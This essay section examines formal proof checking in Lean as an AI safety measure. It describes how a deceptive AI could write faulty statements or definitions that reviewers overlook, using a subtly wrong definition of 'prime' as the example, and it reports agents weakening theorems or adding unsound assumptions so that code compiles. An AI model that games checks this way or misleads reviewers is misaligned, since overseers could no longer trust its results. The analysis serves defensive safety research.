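Claude wrote con-leche, one of Lean's new kernels, which breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may not write the checker. This does no harm as long as a proof has to pass every kernel, since an extra kernel can only reject more proofs. It would matter if people relied on con-leche alone.

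The first premise is the safest of the four, though never certain. A kernel is a small program with a precisely defined job, so people know what would count as a bug. The other premises depend on what people mean and want, which nobody has defined as precisely.

### Can people tell what the statement means?

Miranda (2026) is optimistic, arguing in *Asking the Right Question* that people need to understand only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, with its short statement and enormous proof, is the ideal case. Miranda also warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

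Checking only the statement saves much less work when the definitions are new, as with the Hodge conjecture and its 10,000 lines. A short statement can also mislead. The blog post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, by engineers who work on formal verification, gives an example from software. Suppose somebody translates Python programs into Lean and proves that each translation behaves like the original, assuming the program eventually stops. The theorem then doesn't apply to a web server, which is supposed to run indefinitely.

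AI could help people understand specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidates give different results. The last of these seems the most promising, because people can often judge a concrete case even when they can't compare two formulas. For Green's problem about sums of two sets, the faulty and corrected candidates differ at N = 1, and a number theorist would see at once that Green wasn't asking about that case. However, somebody has to think of the second candidate, and an AI that chooses the cases could leave out the revealing one.

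Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a way to train a translator. Their method counts a formal statement as correctly translated if a prover has proved it and it helps to prove other statements, as its informal counterpart does. A proof alone is weak evidence, since faulty statements accumulate among those that get proved. Usefulness is a better test because a vacuous theorem, for instance, is almost useless in later proofs. But a lemma wrongly restricted to primes is as useful as the correct version if later proofs apply it only to primes.

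### Who writes the statement?

The risk depends on who writes the statement and on whether the AI's errors are honest mistakes or deliberate. A deceptive AI would write a wrong statement because it expected reviewers to accept it.

| Who writes what | Example | Risk with an honest AI | What a deceptive AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the statement | Riemann hypothesis | The statement contains a human mistake that makes it easier to prove | It could exploit such a mistake knowingly, but could not create one |
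| AI writes the statement and people review it | AxiomProver's identity from number theory | Reviewers overlook an accidental mistake | It could choose mistakes that reviewers tend to overlook |
| AI writes the statement and its definitions | The classification of finite simple groups comes close, with definitions from the AI-generated library Tau Ceti | A mistake is in a definition that nobody has read | It could put the mistake where people are least likely to look |

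When people write the statement before the AI starts work, even a deceptive AI can only supply a proof or fail to supply one. One commenter on the blog post about theorem proving writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are the commenter's own "(hopefully random) mistakes". This is sensible, but random mistakes can also produce false successes.

Having people write the statement first also limits what the AI can do. Much of mathematical research is working out what to prove, and an AI that only answers questions people have already formalized can't help with that. The more people want from it, the more likely they are to let it write statements and definitions too.

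If people review only the AI's statements, their past performance is a fair guide to how well they will do with an honest AI. Suppose they catch 80% of faulty statements. A deceptive AI that could predict which faulty statements they miss would submit only those, and the reviewers would catch none.

Repeated attempts make errors more likely to get through even if the AI can't predict anything. If reviewers catch each faulty statement with probability 0.8, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

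1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

This also applies to an honest AI that keeps revising a statement until someone approves it, so reviewers should know how many earlier versions were rejected.

Definitions give a deceptive AI the most room to mislead. Suppose a library defines a number n > 1 as prime if it has no divisor from 2 to 1,000 other than n itself. This definition is correct for every number up to a million, so test lemmas about any of those numbers would pass. It first fails at 1,009² = 1,018,081. Under this definition, it is easy to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Let P be the product of all actual primes below 1,000. For every k ≥ 1, the numbers kP − 1 and kP + 1 differ by 2, and neither has a divisor from 2 to 1,000, so both count as prime.

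Anyone who read this definition would notice the error, but a real library has thousands of definitions, and the error could be spread over several of them. Proving a general fact tests a definition better than checking a million examples. For example, no one could prove from the faulty definition that the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime. People, or an unrelated AI, should choose the tests after the definitions are fixed, so that the AI writing the definitions can't tailor them to the tests.

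The evidence so far suggests that when AIs mistranslate statements, they do so by mistake rather than to deceive. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in one-step generation by two models from 2025, and the commenter who writes statements by hand had not seen an AI try to manipulate Lean code. But people would most need this kind of control for systems they can't assume are honest.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. They rank AI-written specifications that people fully audit above handwritten specifications of a few simple properties, because the audited ones can cover more. That ranking is reasonable only if the audit would catch errors a deceptive AI might deliberately introduce.

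### Outside pure mathematics

Mathematics has unusual advantages when it comes to checking statements. Its famous theorems tend to have short statements, Mathlib supplies reviewed definitions, and specialists such as the commenters on Bloom's website notice when a question is wrong.

Scientific computing has fewer of these advantages. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to formalize theorems about numerical software in Lean from complete written proofs. When the researchers supplied exact definitions for a matrix identity, OpenAI's agent Codex formalized it in about four minutes without corrections.

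A theorem about rounding errors took Anthropic's Claude six rounds. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so every addition can introduce a small error. The theorem bounds the total error when a computer adds n numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, until one sum remains. For 1,024 numbers, this takes ten levels of addition.

The written proof assumed "no overflow", meaning that no result is too large for the computer to store. Claude's first version instead used idealized numbers of unlimited size, which cannot overflow. It also assumed an inequality it was supposed to prove and never defined the summation procedure. The researchers found these problems by reading the code and had to explain the main design decisions before Claude got the theorem right.

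In another case, Codex had to prove Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function by a polynomial, for functions of two variables. It first weakened the theorem to one variable. The one-variable version can't replace the full theorem. For example, the function xy is zero on both axes, so expanding it along either axis gives only zero. The instructions had included the sentence "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." After the researchers reminded Codex of this, it restored the full statement with a placeholder for the proof, which Aristotle then supplied.

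Tekriwal and colleagues say agents tend to weaken statements or add unsound assumptions when this makes the code compile. They conclude that human experts must take charge of the specification. Their examples involve no deception, but a reader who checked only that the code compiled would have accepted several wrong theorems.

Claims about the physical world are harder still, because a proof applies to a model of the world and somebody has to show that the model matches reality. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects that using a world model only moves the problem from the proof to the model. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines require a proof that their output is safe. He says biologists don't know nearly enough for such a proof, since they don't even know what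 much of the RNA in the human body does.

A more realistic specification would forbid only a list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine of this kind as a useful early project. But "not on the list" is weaker than "safe for humans", because a dangerous sequence might be missing from it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs an extremely accurate model, and somebody has to justify the value of ε.

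Their second reply is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but people might not be able to check a model that an AI can use. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and understandable. They instead suggest a proof that holds for a range of possible behavior. For example, the proof might have to show that a car can avoid a pedestrian who moves in any direction at up to running speed. This doesn't require predicting what the pedestrian will do, but on a crowded street the car might never be allowed to move.

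Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build such models, but the assumptions can still be false.

The third and fourth premises also conflict more often outside mathematics. To cover more of what people care about, a specification has to describe more of the world. For a nuclear reactor's control software, it might have to include the programming language, the chip and the physics of the reactor. The engineers point out in their blog post that every added layer makes the statement longer, which creates a new reviewing problem. This conflict doesn't arise for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its one-line statement covers everything people wanted to know.

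Statements about an AI's own behavior can be especially hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens after someone follows it, so the specification needs a detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

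Even with a clear specification, proving anything about a large neural network takes enormous resources. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this by having AI turn what the network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could match neural networks at what they do best.

Some supporters of formal methods have a more modest goal. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* recommends proofs as one layer of defense among several, for example to secure the software that contains an AI. It rejects the idea of proving that an AI is "correct" and treats human values as too vague to specify. A proof can show that the containment software meets its specification, but attackers may still exploit something the specification leaves out, such as the physical behavior of the hardware. This more modest goal fits the evidence from mathematics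 better, because the specifications can be fairly short and exact.

### Belief without understanding

Even pure mathematicians disagree about what a Lean proof gives them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Referees could not fully check the proof, so he later led a project to prove the conjecture formally.

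Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, also believes claims that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He gives the example of trying to imagine a straight line crossing a circle three times. Anyone who tries will fail, and the attempt convinces them that it is impossible. In his view, Lean automates the skeptic's part in such an exercise, but a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for doing the exercise oneself.

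*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares formal proofs with chess programs. A neural network can beat a grandmaster even though nobody can extract its insight into chess from the numbers inside it. People accept it as a program because it runs. Nesterov also says mathematicians boasted about a formal standard of proof, but he calls the idea that they ever worked to it a "convenient lie" because he knows of none who submitted papers written that way.

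The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton are much more hostile. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call "industrial pollution". They argue that so many unread papers will exhaust the attention of the people who could separate good results from noise.

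Mathematicians already rely on proofs they haven't read. Few people ever read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and everyone else trusted the specialists. A Lean proof is better in one respect, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But someone who can't judge Mathlib's definition of the zeta function still has to trust the experts who reviewed it.

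DeMillo and Lipton's argument is stronger for statements than for proofs. Readers and commenters discovered that Erdős had left out two words in Problem 918, and only Green could explain which functions he had meant. A kernel could not have done either of these things. For proofs, Lean can save the attention DeMillo and Lipton want to protect, because people can spend their time on the statement and leave the steps to the kernel.

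On the Xena blog, Buzzard argues that Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper is right, but that Lean's past bug doesn't make its checks nearly worthless.

For the safety proposal, a true theorem could be enough even if nobody understood its proof, but people also need understanding to notice that a theorem is about the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's researchers needed outside experts to learn that Erdős had misstated Problem 75. If mathematicians stopped studying proofs because a program had checked them, fewer people might eventually be able to check the statements. Miranda describes an early sign of this problem. A colleague had noticed students who were sure they had found something with AI but could not explain why or catch errors in it.
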